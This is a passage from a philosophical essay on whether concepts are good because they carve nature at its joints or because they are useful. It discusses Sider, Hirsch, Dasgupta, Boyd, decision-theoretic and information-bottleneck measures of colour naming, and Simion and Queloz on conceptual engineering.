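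Sider thinks this value is too basic to derive from anything else, but he offers several considerations in its support. One is that beliefs aim to conform to the world. If the world consists of things and certain privileged relations among them, and a believer also represents things and relations, then full conformity requires the believer's relations to be the privileged ones. This argument works only if using a concept amounts to representing it as privileged. People who call a region bred don't seem to be claiming that the diagonal is one of the world's own divisions. If they were, they would believe something false, and the ordinary aim of truth would be enough to explain their mistake.

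He also points to how much people value scientific discoveries, which scientists state in joint-carving terms, and to how disappointing it is to conclude that beauty or justice is only a projection of how we think. But a defender of the usefulness view can say that people value these discoveries for what they explain and predict.

Sider's argument from a series of imagined cases is harder to answer. In the first case, the physical world is as we ordinarily take it to be. In the second, the world contains only points and regions of spacetime with various properties. In the third, it is fundamentally a wave function in a space of enormously many dimensions. In the fourth, a computer simulation produces our experiences, and in the fifth, the believer is a lone brain in empty space whose states arise by chance. Our ordinary beliefs are true in the first case and false in the last. Sider thinks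 that what we care about in inquiry has begun to disappear well before the beliefs become false, and concludes that we must care about more than truth. Many readers will find this plausible. But most people also have beliefs about what tables are ultimately made of, and those would be false quite early in the series. Readers' sense that something has been lost may be a reaction to the falsity of those beliefs.

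He also warns that if the world's structure were only a projection of our interests, the truths of physics would be no better, objectively, than truths stated in scrambled, grue-like terms. In that case, he says, "the postmodernist forces of darkness have won". Realists would find this unwelcome, but that isn't evidence that structure is objective.

### Hirsch's strange languages

Eli Hirsch had already found how difficult it is to say what is wrong with strange classifications. Hirsch (1993), in *Dividing reality*, asks why it seems reasonable for words to divide up the world in the ordinary ways, and calls this the *division problem*. He works with invented languages, one of which Heller (1996), in *Practically Strange*, describes in a review of the book. The Gricular language has no word for green things and no word for circular things. It has these instead:

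- "gricular", for anything green or circular,
- "grincular", for anything green or not circular, and
- "ngricular", for anything circular or not green.

Its speakers can say that a leaf is green by calling it both gricular and grincular. A thing that fits both words must be green, because otherwise it would have to be both circular and not circular. They can say that a coin is circular by calling it both gricular and ngricular. Gricular speakers can therefore say anything that English speakers can say with "green" and "circular".

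This makes Gricular a purer test than grue. Someone who generalises with *grue* will probably make false predictions about emeralds, but Gricular speakers don't have to. They can look at a million emeralds and predict that the next will be both gricular and grincular. They may have the same evidence, expectations and success as we do. Most people still feel that something about the language is irrational, and the problem is to identify what.

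Hirsch considered many answers, including appeals to natural kinds and to practical matters such as economy and what speakers find salient. Economy matters somewhat, since Gricular speakers need two words where we need one. But that makes their language inconvenient rather than irrational, and how inconvenient depends on how often they want to mention green things. Heller reports that Hirsch rejected one proposal after another and was drawn to *division relativism*, the conclusion that the strange languages are just as reasonable as English, though he could hardly bring himself to accept it. In the last chapters Hirsch develops the response he thought most promising, that some concepts necessarily depend on others. Perhaps nobody could understand "gricular" without first understanding "green" and "circular".

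The usefulness view is compatible with most of this. Human eyes respond to green things and not to things that are green or circular, so Gricular would be a poor tool for us, and that may be all that makes it strange. Sider thinks Hirsch makes a good case both that we ought to speak in joint-carving terms and that this is hard to defend. Gricular is defective under Sider's own strong thesis but apparently not under his weak one, because "both gricular and grincular" and "green" express the same fact.

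### Dasgupta's challenge

In *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), Shamik Dasgupta argues that even if the world has natural properties, realists can't explain why anyone should care about them. The realists he criticizes hold that certain properties are special independently of us, that theories should use those properties, and that this "should" is just as independent of us.

As Andrews sets out the argument, realists must explain how a metaphysical status gives rise to a value. They might answer that a theory ought to match the world's natural structure. But anyone can define a rival set of *gratural* properties, with grue in place of green, and say that theories ought to match the world's gratural structure. Realists can't settle the matter by adding that naturalness is itself natural and graturalness isn't, because the importance of being natural is what's in dispute. Dasgupta thinks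 that appeals to laws, causation and induction also fail. He tells realists not to use the name "naturalness" until they have shown that it "is something that should guide our theorizing". David Lewis had used the example of a person called Armstrong, who doesn't get mighty biceps from the name, to make a similar complaint in other debates.

Dasgupta thinks the failure suggests a return to something like Goodman's view that the world is "a structureless mess onto which we project our own categorizations". Someone who holds the usefulness view doesn't have to go that far, and can accept that electrons really do resemble one another more than they resemble cows.

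*Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) discusses a reply, based on a suggestion by Jonathan Schaffer, that perhaps it is part of the meaning of "should" that scientists should look for laws stated in natural terms. Someone who introduces a different relation, "shmould", and observes that scientists shmould look for gratural laws has then changed the subject. Sider doesn't think this reply is enough, and compares it with Peter Strawson's claim that induction is reasonable because that is part of what "reasonable" means. Members of an imaginary society might become *less* confident that the next raven will be black with each black raven they see, and they could defend this practice by saying it is part of what they mean by "reasonable".

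Sider's own reply depends on an account of objectivity. Whether a cocktail of sour apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass is a martini isn't an objective matter. English speakers could have used "martini" a little more narrowly, the word would have done the same job, and neither usage fits the world better. Suppose there is a single atom of lithium on Mars, and define "lithium-minus" to cover all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, "There is lithium on Mars" would have been false. Sider says the sentence is still objectively true, because lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. On this account, a claim fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under some other meaning that does the same job and is as natural as the actual one. If an obligation to look for laws is partly a matter of natural properties, then its gratural counterpart is far less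 natural and doesn't make the obligation less objective.

This is consistent, but it uses naturalness to decide which alternatives count, and Dasgupta was asking why we should use it to decide anything. Sider more or less accepts that, and says he is not trying to convince Dasgupta or "even a fence-sitter", only to show that a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced.

Andrews finds this too defensive. He suggests that realists deny that every value needs an explanation and treat the value of natural properties as intrinsic. He then puts Dasgupta's question to anti-realists: if the properties that matter are the ones theorists prefer, why should those preferences matter? Anti-realists who can't answer are also relying on an unexplained value. Wilhelm explores a different reply, that theorising in natural terms is more valuable because of what explanation is, or what objective value is. A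 critic can define a grue-like counterpart of explanation. One response Wilhelm considers is that the greater value of real explanation doesn't reduce to any other fact about value.

Andrews's question is a fair one for the usefulness view, and it has a partial answer. Someone who wants to predict eclipses has a reason to use concepts that help predict them, without appeal to any further value. That leaves open whether the person's goals are worth having. The realists' case is less persuasive. They have shown that their view is consistent, but they have given people who don't already share it little reason to think that natural terms are better apart from their usefulness.

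### Boyd on kinds and causal structure

In papers from the late 1980s onwards, the philosopher of science Richard Boyd defended a position that takes something from each side. According to his *accommodation thesis*, generalising from known cases to new ones works reliably when scientists' categories fit the causal structure of what they study. For Boyd, a natural kind is a category that contributes to successful induction and explanation in this way.

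Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some wavelengths of light and not others. As far as anyone knows, none of this depends on whether someone has looked at the stone before the year 3000. *Green* therefore picks out a property that these causes tend to preserve from one emerald to the next, and *grue* doesn't. This won't satisfy a determined sceptic, who can point out that people learned about chromium by induction, and can invent grue-like hypotheses about chromium too. But Boyd was explaining why some inductions succeed in a world like ours, and didn't claim to justify induction to someone who accepts none of it.

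Boyd thought that many kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that tend to occur together because some of them make the others more likely, or because common mechanisms maintain them all. He didn't require the members of a kind to share an essence. Biological species were his main example. No single trait has to be present in every tiger, but interbreeding and common descent keep a large set of traits together, so a zoologist who observes a few of them can infer many of the rest.

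Boyd also held that kinds are natural relative to the aims of a discipline. The world contains many causal structures, and different inquiries depend on different ones. Pluto belongs with the Kuiper Belt objects for an astronomer who wants to know how its orbit arose, and with the large round moons for one who studies its mountains and glaciers. On Boyd's account, both groupings can be natural kinds, each for its own purposes. The account gives no reason to expect a further fact about which is the real concept of a planet.

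Boyd therefore agrees with the joint-carving view that good scientific concepts work because they fit the world, and that wanting a category to fit doesn't make it fit. Scientists can be wrong for centuries about whether a category fits. He agrees with the usefulness view that aims help determine which divisions count, and that a kind can be good even if it is far from fundamental. On this account, Dasgupta's question also has a simple answer, which is that people should care about causal structure because they want to make reliable inferences.

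Someone like Sider will object that the value of fitting the world now depends on having that aim. If red fluid and blue fluid behave differently, the people who divide their universe into bred and rue will be bad at predicting what the fluid will do, and Boyd can say that they have the wrong categories for the purpose. But if colour makes no difference to anything else in that universe, he can say much less against them.

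## How the usefulness of a concept can be measured

Boyd ties good categories to the aims of an inquiry, but he doesn't say how much better one category is than another for a given aim. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can quantify that difference. It also separates what a person's goal contributes to a concept's value from what the world contributes.

### The value of a way of sorting

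*Utility* is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 50% chance of a utility of +4 and a 50% chance of a utility of −10 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.

We can treat a set of concepts as a *partition*, which divides the possible states of the world into cells so that each state falls into exactly one. A person who uses the partition finds out which cell the actual state is in, and then acts without knowing anything more. The value of a partition *P* is

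V(*P*) = Σ<sub>*C*</sub> Pr(*C*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *C*].

Here *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of action *a* in state *s*. For each cell *C*, we find the action with the highest expected utility given only that the state is in *C*. We then average these highest expected utilities over all cells, weighting each by the cell's probability.

Suppose a wood contains four equally common kinds of mushroom: red and edible, red and poisonous, brown and edible, and brown and poisonous. A forager gets +4 from eating an edible mushroom, −10 from eating a poisonous one, and 0 from leaving it alone. Half the mushrooms of each colour are poisonous, so for a forager who sorts by colour, eating one has an expected utility of −3. The forager leaves them all, and the sorting is worth 0. A forager who sorts by edibility eats the edible half and leaves the rest, so this sorting is worth 0.5 ×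 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 per mushroom.

A dyer who walks through the same wood wants red mushrooms for their pigment. Gathering a red one has a utility of +6, gathering a brown one −1, and leaving one 0. Sorting by colour has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, because the dyer gathers only the red ones. If the dyer sorts by edibility, half of each group is red, so gathering has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 in both groups. The dyer therefore gathers everything and gets 2.5, the same as without sorting.

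| Way of sorting | Value to the forager | Value to the dyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 |
| By colour | 0 | 3 |
| By edibility | 2 | 2.5 |
| By both | 2 | 3 |

Changing the goal reverses the ranking of colour and edibility. But for a given goal, the properties of the mushrooms determine how useful each way of sorting is. If every red mushroom were poisonous and every brown one edible, sorting by colour would be worth 2 to the forager, as much as sorting by edibility.

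The formula doesn't solve Goodman's problem about *grue*, because it takes everyone's probabilities as given, including those of a jeweller who expects blue emeralds.

### Why the finest sorting is not the best

For both people, sorting by colour and edibility together does at least as well as sorting by either alone. More generally, a finer partition is never worse than a coarser one, as long as it is no harder to use. If someone splits a cell in two, they can still take the action that was best for the whole cell in both halves, and get the same expected utility as before. If a different action is better in one half, they can now take it there.

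In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about sources of information. Applied to partitions, it implies that one partition is at least as valuable as another for every goal only if it draws all the distinctions the other draws. Sorting by colour misses some distinctions that sorting by edibility draws, and vice versa, so each is more valuable for some goals, and no ranking of the two by practical value can hold for everyone.

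If concepts took no effort to learn or use, the best set would have a separate concept for every possible state. Nobody could learn or remember such a set, so a realistic measure has to subtract the effort that concepts require. Suppose that learning and remembering each cell takes effort worth 0.1. Sorting by edibility is then worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 to the forager, and sorting by both edibility and colour is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Applying a concept also takes effort. Anyone can see a mushroom's colour, but finding out whether it is edible may take a test, and if each test takes effort worth more than 2, the forager would do better to go home.

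The formula does not include a way to measure these costs. One could count the concepts, time how long people take to learn them, or measure the length of their definitions, and the choice can change which set of concepts ranks best.

### Inclusiveness and homogeneity

The forager and the dyer each have a single decision to make, but people also use concepts to form beliefs that they may later use in ways they can't foresee. Paul Égré and Cathal O'Madagain proposed a measure of how useful concepts are for forming such beliefs in *Concept Utility* (2019), and O'Madagain summarises and applies it in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level* (2019). They start from the idea that we want our beliefs to be both plausible and informative. Suppose someone sees a bluebird lay a blue egg. It is safe to believe that this bird laid a blue egg, but that belief gives little information about other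 birds. "All birds lay blue eggs" would be much more informative, but it is false. "Bluebirds lay blue eggs" is a reasonable compromise.

Two features of a concept affect these two qualities of belief. A concept's *inclusiveness* is the number of things it applies to, and its *homogeneity* is how alike those things are. O’Madagain defines homogeneity as

(number of properties the things share) / (number of properties that distinguish them),

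counted over a fixed list of properties that the observer can discern. Suppose that the list has ten properties. If bluebirds share eight of them and differ in two, *bluebird* scores 8/2 = 4. If the birds in a certain garden share only four, *bird in this garden* scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and it is riskier to generalise from one of them to the rest.

Widening a concept tends to make it less homogeneous, so a good set of concepts balances inclusiveness against homogeneity. Égré and O'Madagain use this to defend removing Pluto from the planets, on grounds close to Slater's standard of avoiding lonely categories. But a more inclusive concept doesn't always make a statement more informative. For example, "those are all grey wagtails" is more informative than "those are all birds". O'Madagain answers that a good scheme also contains narrow, highly homogeneous concepts at its lower levels.

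O'Madagain concludes that some sets of concepts are objectively better than others, and that people who know more about a subject will probably have better concepts for it. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a mechanic tells his doctor that he has rheumatism in his head, and she replies that rheumatism affects only the joints. O'Madagain thinks the mechanic has a reason to adopt the doctor's concept in his own thinking, even if the two of them just use the word differently, because grouping headaches with joint pain would lead him to worse generalisations.

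However, this objectivity depends on which properties are on the list. O'Madagain leaves off grue-like properties and relies on the observer's perceptual abilities to supply the rest. He has to leave some off, because counting all of what David Lewis calls abundant properties can't measure resemblance. On the joint-carving view, the list should contain the natural properties. If it instead contains the properties the observer can perceive, an observer with different senses could correctly give the same concepts different scores.

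Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023), in *Conceptualization for intended action*, think that goals enter even earlier. They compare concepts to handles that let an agent direct one action at many similar things, and they argue that which things seem similar depends on what the agent intends to do. To the dyer, two red mushrooms are much alike even if one is deadly. If they are right, nobody can measure homogeneity before specifying a goal. In their model, an agent estimates how useful the available concepts would be for an action, acts, and adjusts the concepts based on the result. The model is a proposal rather than a finding, and they concede that the wider theory it builds on is not yet testable.

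### Pérez Carballo on epistemic merit

Pérez Carballo asks what makes a concept good *epistemically*, that is, for purposes such as forming accurate, explanatory and fruitful theories. He argues against the joint-carving view, on which better concepts pick out more natural properties. Suppose a property is more natural the simpler its definition in fundamental terms. Creatures with very different bodies might feel pain, so a definition of pain would have to list many physical alternatives. Omitting some would make the definition simpler, so the view implies that *pain in carbon-based beings* is a better concept than *pain*, which is hard to believe. In an example he takes from Ned Hall, *methane* has a simpler definition than *saturated hydrocarbon* but is much less useful to a chemist.

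He also considers defining naturalness by similarity, so that a property is more natural the more alike its two least similar instances are. Narrowing a concept could then never make it less natural, because removing instances can't increase the largest difference between any two. Égré and O’Madagain avoid this result by also giving credit for inclusiveness.

Another of his arguments starts from the idea that good concepts should help to explain the facts that most need explaining. People look for an explanation if three sisters win the three prizes in a raffle, for example, but not if three strangers do. On several of the accounts he considers, which facts most need explaining depends partly on what people already believe, so a concept could correspond to a perfectly natural property without ever helping to explain anything that needed it. Pérez Carballo doesn't claim that any of these arguments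 is decisive, but together they make it doubtful that naturalness alone could explain epistemic merit.

He also warns that a purpose can pick out a ranking of concepts without explaining it. This applies to numerical measures too. Someone could accept that V(*P*) ranks the forager's concepts correctly and still deny that the better ones are better because of their effect on the forager's utility.

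### Colour words as compression

Researchers have tested a measure of this general kind on colour words, for which there is unusually good evidence of how speakers of different languages sort the same things. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* reports that an average of 24 people per language took part and saw the chips one at a time.

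In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used these data, and similar data for English, to test whether languages compress colours into words efficiently. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says one word, and an ideal listener works out as much about the colour as the word allows. The speaker can't reliably tell very similar shades apart, so a *meaning* in the model is a bell-shaped spread of probability around one chip. The spread lies in a three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours reflects how different they look.

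Zaslavsky and colleagues then scored each language with *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

- *Complexity*, I(*M*; *W*), is the mutual information between the speaker's meanings *M* and the words *W*.
- *Accuracy*, I(*W*; *U*), is the mutual information between the words *W* and the colours *U*.

A language with a single word covering all colours scores zero on both measures. A language with two words, each used half the time and with a sharp boundary between them, has a complexity of 1 bit. A language with a separate word for each of the 330 chips would have a complexity of log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits, if all the chips were equally common.

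According to the *information-bottleneck* principle, an efficient language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

F<sub>β</sub> = I(*M*; *W*) − β I(*W*; *U*).

The number β sets how much accuracy matters relative to complexity. Minimising I(*M*; *W*) − β I(*W*; *U*) is equivalent to maximising I(*W*; *U*) − (1/β) I(*M*; *W*), which is the benefit of accuracy minus a penalty of 1/β for each bit of complexity. This benefit is a special case of V(*P*), in which the listener's action is to assign a probability to every colour and its utility is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual colour. Accuracy is then the increase in the listener's expected utility from having the words rather than none.

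Each value of β has a best possible system of words, and no language can do better than the curve these systems form. Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which each language came closest to the best system, and measured how far it fell short. They left out fifteen of the survey's languages so that every estimate would rest on at least five responses per chip. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, at an average β of about 1.03. Under a rival measure, which penalizes the number of words instead of bits of information, the average shortfall was 0.70.

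A small shortfall would mean little if every sensible set of colour words came close to the curve. A further test therefore compared each language with 39 variants, made by rotating its whole system of names around the hues, which moves the boundaries while keeping the pattern. Ninety-three percent of the languages did better than all their variants, and the rest did better than most of theirs. This is good evidence that the position of the boundaries matters, although rotated systems are only one kind of alternative.

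The model also needs an estimate of how often people have to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived theirs from the naming data, which risks circularity, so they tested it on languages they had not used to make the estimate. When they assumed that people need every colour equally often, the average shortfall rose to 0.24. They used a single estimate for all the languages, although a herding community and a fishing community may well talk about different colours.

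As β rises, the best system gains new categories one after another, in roughly the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for how languages add colour terms. The main exception is yellow, which the model predicts will appear before black, white and red. The simplest languages in the survey have words for those three but no dominant word for yellow.

### Later tests and criticisms

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik 2026) reviews much of the later work and shows that the complexity measure is odd in one respect. If each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often people use each word. A language that divides colours into light and dark is then as complex as one that divides them into two random sets of chips, if the word frequencies are the same in both. The random language does worse only on accuracy,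 because similar-looking colours get different words. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also report that Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen (2025) found that adding synonyms to a language often doesn't increase its complexity on this measure, even though people then have more words to learn. Bruneau-Bongard and colleagues got a better fit to the data by including other pressures besides complexity and accuracy.

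*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) also criticises the assumption of an ideal listener, noting that real listeners may fall short of it and that real communication is noisy. The idea that words divide up all of colour space doesn't fit every community either. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* found that speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza people of Tanzania, named on average only 11.7 of the 23 coloured tiles they saw. "Don't know" was the most common response, and each tile received about eight different names across speakers. But most of the groups that individual speakers formed fell within colour categories familiar from other languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues' model allows for some of this, since its best systems have soft boundaries and often leave parts of colour space without a clear name.

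Other researchers have asked whether efficiency is just a by-product of colour categories having simple shapes. A colour category is *convex* if it includes every colour that lies on a straight line between two of its members. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found in 2020 that artificial neural networks learn convex colour systems more easily than non-convex ones. In their review, they report conflicting later results. Koshevoy and Szymanik (2025) found that convexity was closely correlated with optimality on a different measure of efficiency. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) showed that a system can be convex without being efficient, or efficient without being convex. In their analysis, efficiency distinguished real colour systems from hypothetical ones better than convexity did, and convexity added little.

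### What near-optimality shows

So many languages would be unlikely to lie close to the curve if efficiency had played no part in the history of colour words. Evidence of change over time supports this. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a 2022 study by Zaslavsky and others that compared the colour words of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, at two points 40 years apart. Nafaanra had gained new, finer terms but stayed close to optimal, when it might have drifted away without any pressure towards efficiency. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only one language.

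The source of this efficiency is less clear. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which they exchanged signals to tell colours apart. The networks reached a balance of accuracy and complexity much like that of human languages, and this result depended on the signals being discrete. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't require specifically human biology.

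Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated successive generations learning a language from one another and using it to communicate. The resulting colour naming systems were both efficient and similar to human ones. Learning alone, communication alone, and the greater learnability of convex categories didn't produce this result as clearly. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard most such explanations as "how-possibly" explanations, which identify causes that could have produced a pattern without showing that they did.

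If a need for efficient communication shaped our colour words, that would explain why we have them, but it would not by itself give us a reason to keep them. We would also need to want what is being measured, which is how well a simple vocabulary lets listeners work out which colour a speaker means. Most people do want this, so having near-optimal colour words gives them some reason to be content with those words. But a dyer may need a dozen words for shades of red that nobody else can tell apart, so a language that suits the whole community could serve the dyer badly.

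The curve doesn't determine which β a community should adopt either. Culina, one of the simpler languages in the survey, and English both lie close to it, at different points. English speakers can convey colours more precisely than Culina speakers but have more to learn. Whether Culina speakers would be better off with more colour words depends on how much the added precision would be worth to them.

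Efficiency is also measured relative to what people already want to convey. In a society obsessed with caste, a small set of caste terms might be a very efficient way to tell a listener someone's caste, but that efficiency would have no bearing on whether anyone should sort people by caste.

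## Which goals can justify a concept

Suppose a billionaire offers a jeweller a million pounds to sort emeralds with *grue* instead of *green*. Using *grue* would serve the jeweller's goal of making money, but the offer doesn't make *grue* a better concept. Philosophers call an incentive like this a *wrong kind of reason*. In a standard example, a demon threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to desire the mud, if you can, but it doesn't make the mud desirable.

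Defenders of the usefulness view can easily exclude the bribe by counting only the benefits that come from thinking in a concept's terms. The money comes from the billionaire's offer, not from anything that jewellers notice, infer or do because they think in terms of *grue*, and the billionaire could attach the same offer to any other concept. The harder cases are those in which thinking in a concept's terms does help people but leaves them knowing less.

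### Simion's restriction

Simion (2018), in *The ‘Should’ in Conceptual Engineering*, argues that concepts, like beliefs, have the function of representing the world. A good knife is sharp, even if a blunt one would sometimes be better to have, and in the same way a good concept is one that works well epistemically. She proposes that people should revise a concept if and only if

- there is reason to do so, all things considered, and
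- the revision does not lead to epistemic loss, such as knowing less about the world.

Simion thinks the prospect of improvement is enough to justify a new concept, whereas philosophers who recommend new concepts usually begin by finding a defect in the old ones. The improvement can be moral, political or economic, as long as nobody loses knowledge as a result.

Her main test case is the concept *deer*, which covers fallow, red, roe and muntjac deer. She supposes that it matches real biological divisions. Up to 90% of roe deer die in their first year, and she imagines that they suffer further because hunting and conservation laws treat all deer alike. She denies that their suffering would justify a less accurate concept of deer. In another version, excluding red deer from the concept would, through some strange causal chain, help bumblebees live longer and so benefit farmers.

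The bumblebee case resembles the bribe, because the benefit doesn't depend on what anyone infers using the new concept. In the roe deer case, the benefit would come from how hunters and officials think. But lawmakers could get it by writing "roe deer" into the law, without redefining *deer* or depriving zoologists of any knowledge. Simion considers a similar suggestion, that biologists and policymakers could use different concepts, but doubts that it helps, because epistemic and practical considerations could still conflict within policymaking. She also points out that a family who agree to call a cup of tea a "deer" have not re-engineered the concept. That comparison is weak, since a definition in hunting law affects what thousands of people do.

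It is also hard to say what counts as epistemic loss, because most replacements give up some distinction that the old concept drew. Zoologists gained by adopting Carnap's *piscis*, for instance, but they gave up a concept that grouped whales with the other animals people hunt from boats. If every such loss ruled out a revision, hardly any revision would be allowed. Simion presumably means an overall loss. But then someone has to decide which knowledge matters more, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering what people want the knowledge for.

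Other critics think her restriction fits *deer* better than it fits social concepts. Sally Haslanger has proposed revising the concept *woman* to serve feminist goals. Simion replies that if the existing concept represents women well, people should leave it alone, though she suspects that it has bad social effects because it misrepresents them. *No Epistemic Trouble for Engineering ‘Woman’* (2018) objects that the primary function of social concepts is to shape the world, not just to represent it. *Ideology and normativity* recommends allowing epistemic loss when using the new concept can change the world in ways that make the concept accurate. For instance, if officials start treating a group of people as citizens before the law does, the law may later change to recognize them as citizens.

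A simpler amendment would treat epistemic loss as a reason against revising a concept, but one that large enough gains could outweigh. Simion's view is closer to this than it first appears, because she allows that people could permissibly revise a perfectly adequate concept if millions of lives depended on it. She denies only that this would improve the concept. The remaining disagreement is largely about what "a good concept" means.

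### Queloz on the authority of concepts

Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why people who are urged to adopt a new concept should let it guide what they think and do. He calls this the *authority problem*. Someone can understand a concept without living by it, as an ethnographer may know exactly what the Sabbath requires and still work every Saturday. Following Adrian Moore, Queloz calls her use of the concept *disengaged* and that of the people she studies *engaged*. A concept has authority for people to the extent that they have reason to make engaged use of it.

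One possible answer is that people should adopt a concept because it is more precise or consistent than the one they have. Kevin Scharp, for example, considers the concept of truth inconsistent and has proposed replacing it with two concepts that avoid its paradoxes. Queloz thinks greater precision or consistency may be a good enough reason in logic, where people already want consistency, but he denies that it is enough in general.

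The first is Michael Tooley's work on the concept *person*. The everyday concept is vague, and people disagree about how it bears on abortion. In the 1970s Tooley proposed a sharper one, on which only a being with a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences is a person with a serious right to life. Newborn babies don't meet this condition, so under the new concept, infanticide is permissible in cases where most people find it abhorrent. Queloz asks why anyone should accept that for the sake of precision. He borrows Wittgenstein's point that someone who wants to cut bread won't thank you for a razor blade because it is sharper than a bread knife. This doesn't refute Tooley, who had arguments about what gives a being a right to life and could say that the common reaction is a prejudice. But those arguments would have to persuade people, since the precision of his concept gives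 them little reason to act on it.

The other example is a debate between Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams about liberty. People usually think that liberty and equality can conflict. Dworkin held that "integrity among our concepts is itself a value", and defined liberty as a right that everyone has equally, so that the conflict could not arise. If a town votes by a fair procedure to stop a landowner from building on her own field, and the decision respects everyone's rights, she has lost no liberty in Dworkin's sense. Williams thought this definition left out what people mainly care about when they talk about liberty, which is not being in someone else's power. The landowner still has that concern after Dworkin redefines the word. Queloz concludes that our concepts of liberty and equality should conflict, because the concerns behind them conflict.

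Williams also argued on political grounds that democracy depends on the consent of people who lose votes, and that telling them they have misunderstood the word "liberty" is a poor way to keep that consent. Dworkin could reply that the town can acknowledge the landowner's disappointment without calling it a loss of liberty. Whether that would satisfy her is partly an empirical question, and neither side has offered much evidence.

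### How to specify a concept's function

If a concept's authority depends on what it does for people, we have to find out what it does. Herman Cappelen has argued that this is hard, because a concept has countless effects, which vary from one context to another, so picking out a few of them as its function looks arbitrary. One can always say that the function of the concept *liberty* is to let people think about liberty, but that is uninformative.

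A common solution borrows biology's definition of a function. The heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is its function. Likewise, a concept's function would be the effects that led people to keep it and pass it on. Queloz accepts that this identifies functions, but not that it gives anyone a reason to want them performed. If a concept spread because it helped stabilise an oppressive regime, a better version by this standard would stabilise the regime more effectively. The approach also can't assign a function to a concept that nobody has used yet.

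He therefore defines functions by the concerns people have now, including their needs, interests, desires, projects and aspirations. On this account, a concept has a function if using it tends, in favourable circumstances, to help satisfy one of its users' present concerns. Users have some reason to adopt the concept if they would still endorse the concern on reflection and can satisfy it better with the concept than without it.

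People can apply a concept without thinking about the concern it serves. Someone who sees smoke, applies the concept *fire* and leaves the building is responding to the smoke and the fire. Their wish to stay out of danger explains why they have reason to be sensitive to fires. Queloz thinks such concerns also explain why philosophers worry that a new concept will change the subject. People want the new concept to answer their old questions when those questions express concerns they still have.

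Other philosophers are still working out what a function is. Kazankov (2025) agrees that we should consider concepts' functions when assessing them, and argues that an account of those functions has to fit how people generally understand tools. This matters because people distinguish between what a tool is for and what it happens to be good for. A heavy dictionary makes a decent doorstop, but its editors don't consider that use when they revise it. Queloz's definition, taken alone, would count both uses as functions for anyone who wants to keep a door open, although he can say that this concern gives people little reason to prefer one dictionary to another.

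### From concerns to needs

In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz argues that concerns aren't enough to determine which concepts people should use. One alternative he considers is Ingo Brigandt's view that some scientific concepts have a goal built into them. Geneticists used the classical concept of a gene to predict patterns of inheritance. William Bateson's version assumed that each gene corresponded to one trait. T. H. Morgan's allowed a gene to affect many traits and many genes to affect one trait. It made better predictions, so it was an improvement by geneticists' own standard. But few concepts outside science have such a clear goal. An ideological concept might also achieve its built-in goal perfectly, and a critic needs some way to object to the goal itself.

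Looking to people's wider concerns avoids both problems but raises another. Two people with the same concern may need different concepts, because one of them can smell things the other can't, or lives somewhere more dangerous. Queloz therefore says that a *conceptual need* arises from three things together:

- people's concerns,
- their capacities and limitations, and
- the circumstances in which they pursue those concerns.

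People need a concept, in his sense, if using it is especially helpful for satisfying a concern with which they critically identify. This is a weak kind of need, since the concept must be more helpful than the alternatives but doesn't have to be indispensable.

One of his examples is the concept of causation. It is useful to people because they want to change the world to their advantage, they can intervene in it, and it responds regularly enough for them to learn what their interventions do. Intelligent trees that could watch but never act would have no use for the concept. The concept of health would be pointless for creatures whose physical condition never changed. Knowing what the concept of health is for gives some guidance about how to revise it. Doctors who want to know whom to treat may need a concept that marks where treatment would help. An insurer assessing the same patients wants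 to predict what they will cost, and may need to draw the line somewhere else.

Queloz's account of *honour* shows how needs can disappear. Suppose that people want to keep their property, that thieves can easily carry it off, and that no institution reliably enforces property rights. People who treat even a small theft as an insult that demands revenge, whatever the consequences for themselves, will discourage thieves. These conditions held in the American South in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, where much of the valuable property was cattle. Where police and courts protect property, people no longer have this reason to think in terms of honour. The concept may still meet other needs, and Queloz notes that some writers see honour as a force for moral reform.

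This analysis is more informative than saying that honour has outlived its usefulness, because it identifies conditions that a historian can look for. But Queloz admits that building such a model takes a lot of interpretation. Another historian could start from people's concern for status and reach a different verdict on the concept today. Queloz replies that interpreters can't make just any claim fit the evidence. That is true, but several incompatible claims may fit it about equally well.

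### Two levels of reasons

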